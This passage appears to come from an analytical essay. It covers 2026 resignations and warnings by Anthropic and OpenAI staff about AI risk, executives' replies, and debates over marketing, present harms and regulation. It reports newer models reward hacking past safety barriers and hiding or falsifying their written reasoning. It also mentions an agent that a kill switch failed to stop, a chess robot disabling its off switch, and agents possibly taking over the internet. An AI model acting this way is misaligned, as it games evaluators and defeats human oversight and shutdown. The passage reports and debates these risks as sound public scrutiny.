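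On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, posted that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he was criticising his own work. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

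Several current employees publicly agreed with him, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Hubinger said that, in his personal view, the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The press soon attributed similar figures to others, as it had done with Legg's remarks in 2014. The New Indian Express credited Coxon with a 10 per cent estimate, and Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* presented Hubinger's estimate as a warning from Anthropic.

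David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI the following month, had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and helped draft the company's framework for dangerous models. He wrote about OpenAI's culture in an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length. He argued that the company started from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose. He was criticizing iterative deployment, the policy of learning from use that OpenAI had developed after GPT-2. Robinson preferred the approach of nuclear plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says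 company’s safety culture is broken*, to a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent.

Robinson recognised that the comparison has a limit. Engineers know how a reactor overheats and can add barriers that fail independently, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether a very capable model will behave well when people aren't watching it. Robinson therefore asked for more use of safety experts from other fields, and for new science before anyone builds much more capable systems.

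Then, on 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their newest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Her sources described two difficulties:

- Laboratories train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety barriers.
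- Researchers used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before it answered. The newest models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

The first is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated in 2016 with a robot that switched off its camera. The second undermines one of the main ways of detecting reward hacking.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, a large number for such a story, but she named none of them and some worked outside the companies. Two dozen people can't show what most of several thousand employees think. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, which would be the best check on Mills's account. Some staff had already voiced their concerns under their own names. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic,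 for instance, said in a statement attached to the petition Pacing the Frontier that the speed of AI pressured laboratories to cut corners on safety.

Resignations like these show that the companies' managers failed to persuade some of their own experts that safety came first. But a questioning attitude, the other part of the IAEA's definition, would also produce such resignations, so they don't prove that the warnings had no effect, as is usually assumed. The people who left had that attitude and made some sacrifice to act on it. They had no way to stop the work, so they left. The early warnings seem to have shaped how individuals in the field think much more than how its companies make decisions.

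### What the companies' leaders answered

The leaders mostly agreed with their critics about the danger. On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He warned, according to The New Indian Express, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman replied that pacing AI did not mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said companies should start coordinating without waiting for a law.

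A company gives up little by asking everyone to slow down if it keeps going at the same speed until they do. The request was at least consistent with Anthropic's reasons for weakening its promise in February, since a joint slowdown would not give anyone the lead. But in June, before any of this, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* had described a pattern of warnings followed by larger models and preparations to sell shares. Amodei had also called for binding regulation that month. The White House answered with a document in which six companies promised to police themselves, which is far weaker than the laws and regulators that the IAEA considers the basis of a safety culture.

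The companies gave more concrete answers to their own staff. After Robinson's essay, OpenAI said it paused training or held models back when it needed to. It told Mills for her article that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. A delay like that is the right kind of evidence, but so far the only source for it is Anthropic itself.

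Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with almost everyone. He called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if the experiments really were unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models, so dismissing the concerns suits Huang's commercial interests. But his demand for consistency is reasonable, and neither Amodei nor Altman has fully met it.

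### Was it all marketing?

In his Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that the public should not have accepted the laboratories' story. He says the industry has encouraged a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and whose brilliance makes their inventions seem dangerous. It also treats technical progress as a law of nature. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the programme that Hubinger's 10 per cent was "not unreasonable".

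Employees strongly deny that they are marketing anything. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers wondered whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way after Anthropic went public. People who gave up money when they left OpenAI are more convincing on this point than anyone who stayed.

The simplest version of the marketing theory, in which companies invented the fear to make their products sound powerful, is wrong, because several early warnings could not have helped to sell a chatbot. Good warned of human extinction in 1959, when no company was trying to build an ultraintelligent machine. Legg wrote his thesis two years before he co-founded DeepMind, and the company still had no product when he gave his 2011 interview. Brockman raised the possibility of everyone dying in a private email to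 Musk.

Concern about AI risk also had commercial uses for laboratories. DeepMind found some of its first investors through the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, where fearing AGI helped people make contacts. OpenAI's founders used their mission to compete with Google for researchers. Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed, wanted to "frame" the release of powerful language models as well as to prevent harm. A sincere warning can still bring in money, and a company that profits from one has less reason to ask whether it is true.

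Ball can accept most of this history. He says that the industry drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that its leaders now seem to believe their own myth. Evidence that they are sincere doesn't answer his complaint, which is about who gets to define the problem. He has a strong case against treating employees' estimates as expert measurements. In 2011 Legg gave a range of 5 to 50 per cent. In 2026 Hubinger said more than 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50 per cent. They were answering slightly different questions, but fifteen years of progress in AI have not visibly narrowed the range. Some critics call such claims unscientific because nobody can check them.

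That is a reason to distrust the numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Ball's account of how the story spread can't show that either, because an industry could exaggerate its importance and also be building something it can't control.

The events of 2026 offer a little more evidence about motives. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its sale of shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Such a warning seems unlikely to attract investors, but a company must tell them about serious risks, and doing so protects it if they later sue. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their original price for the first time on the morning of Mills's report. One morning's trading proves very little, but it gives little sign that investors saw the staff's fears as advertising.

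### Distraction from present harms

When the 2023 statement came out, Bove reported the objection that talk of extinction drew attention away from the misinformation and bias AI was already producing. Some critics thought executives such as Altman were diverting attention deliberately.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 article that the wish to build AGI comes from a cluster of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, laboratories use the language of safety to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They also argued that engineers cannot properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, and urged researchers to build programs for defined tasks,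 which they can test.

The engineering argument is the stronger of the two, and Robinson concedes much of it by calling for new science. The history of the movements may explain why certain people found AGI attractive, but it doesn't change the reason Omohundro's chess robot has to disable its off switch.

It is less clear whether one concern displaces the other. OpenAI's report on GPT-2 describes tests for bias as well as for fake news, and Bostrom worried in 2015 that nearer problems would crowd out longer-term ones. But attention is scarce in government. Clark's imaginary official can study AI only by taking staff away from something else or by giving more work to people who are already too busy. Studying superintelligence may well take time away from problems such as a biased hiring program, and extinction will sound more urgent when the two compete.

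### Who gains from regulation?

Critics also suspect that leading companies want strict rules because small competitors could not afford them. A safety law that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a $20 billion-a-year company, but half the revenue of a $20 million-a-year start-up. In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Altman proposed to Congress that the government should license the most powerful models.

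Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, and Altman said at the time that rules should not burden them. In early 2015, when he had no AI laboratory to protect, he had also called for an agency to oversee superhuman AI. The proposal therefore did not begin as a defence of OpenAI's market, though his motives may have changed as the company grew.

Large companies can also gain from rules that are too weak. Tom's Hardware notes that an AI safety bill proposed by Anthropic would apply only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold makes some sense in a law about catastrophes, but a company could have many smaller accidents without the law applying. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that companies that support a law usually try to bend it to their advantage. He wrote that if an official negotiates voluntary promises instead, the companies will assign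 far more people to the talks than the government can and will have all the best information about the technology.
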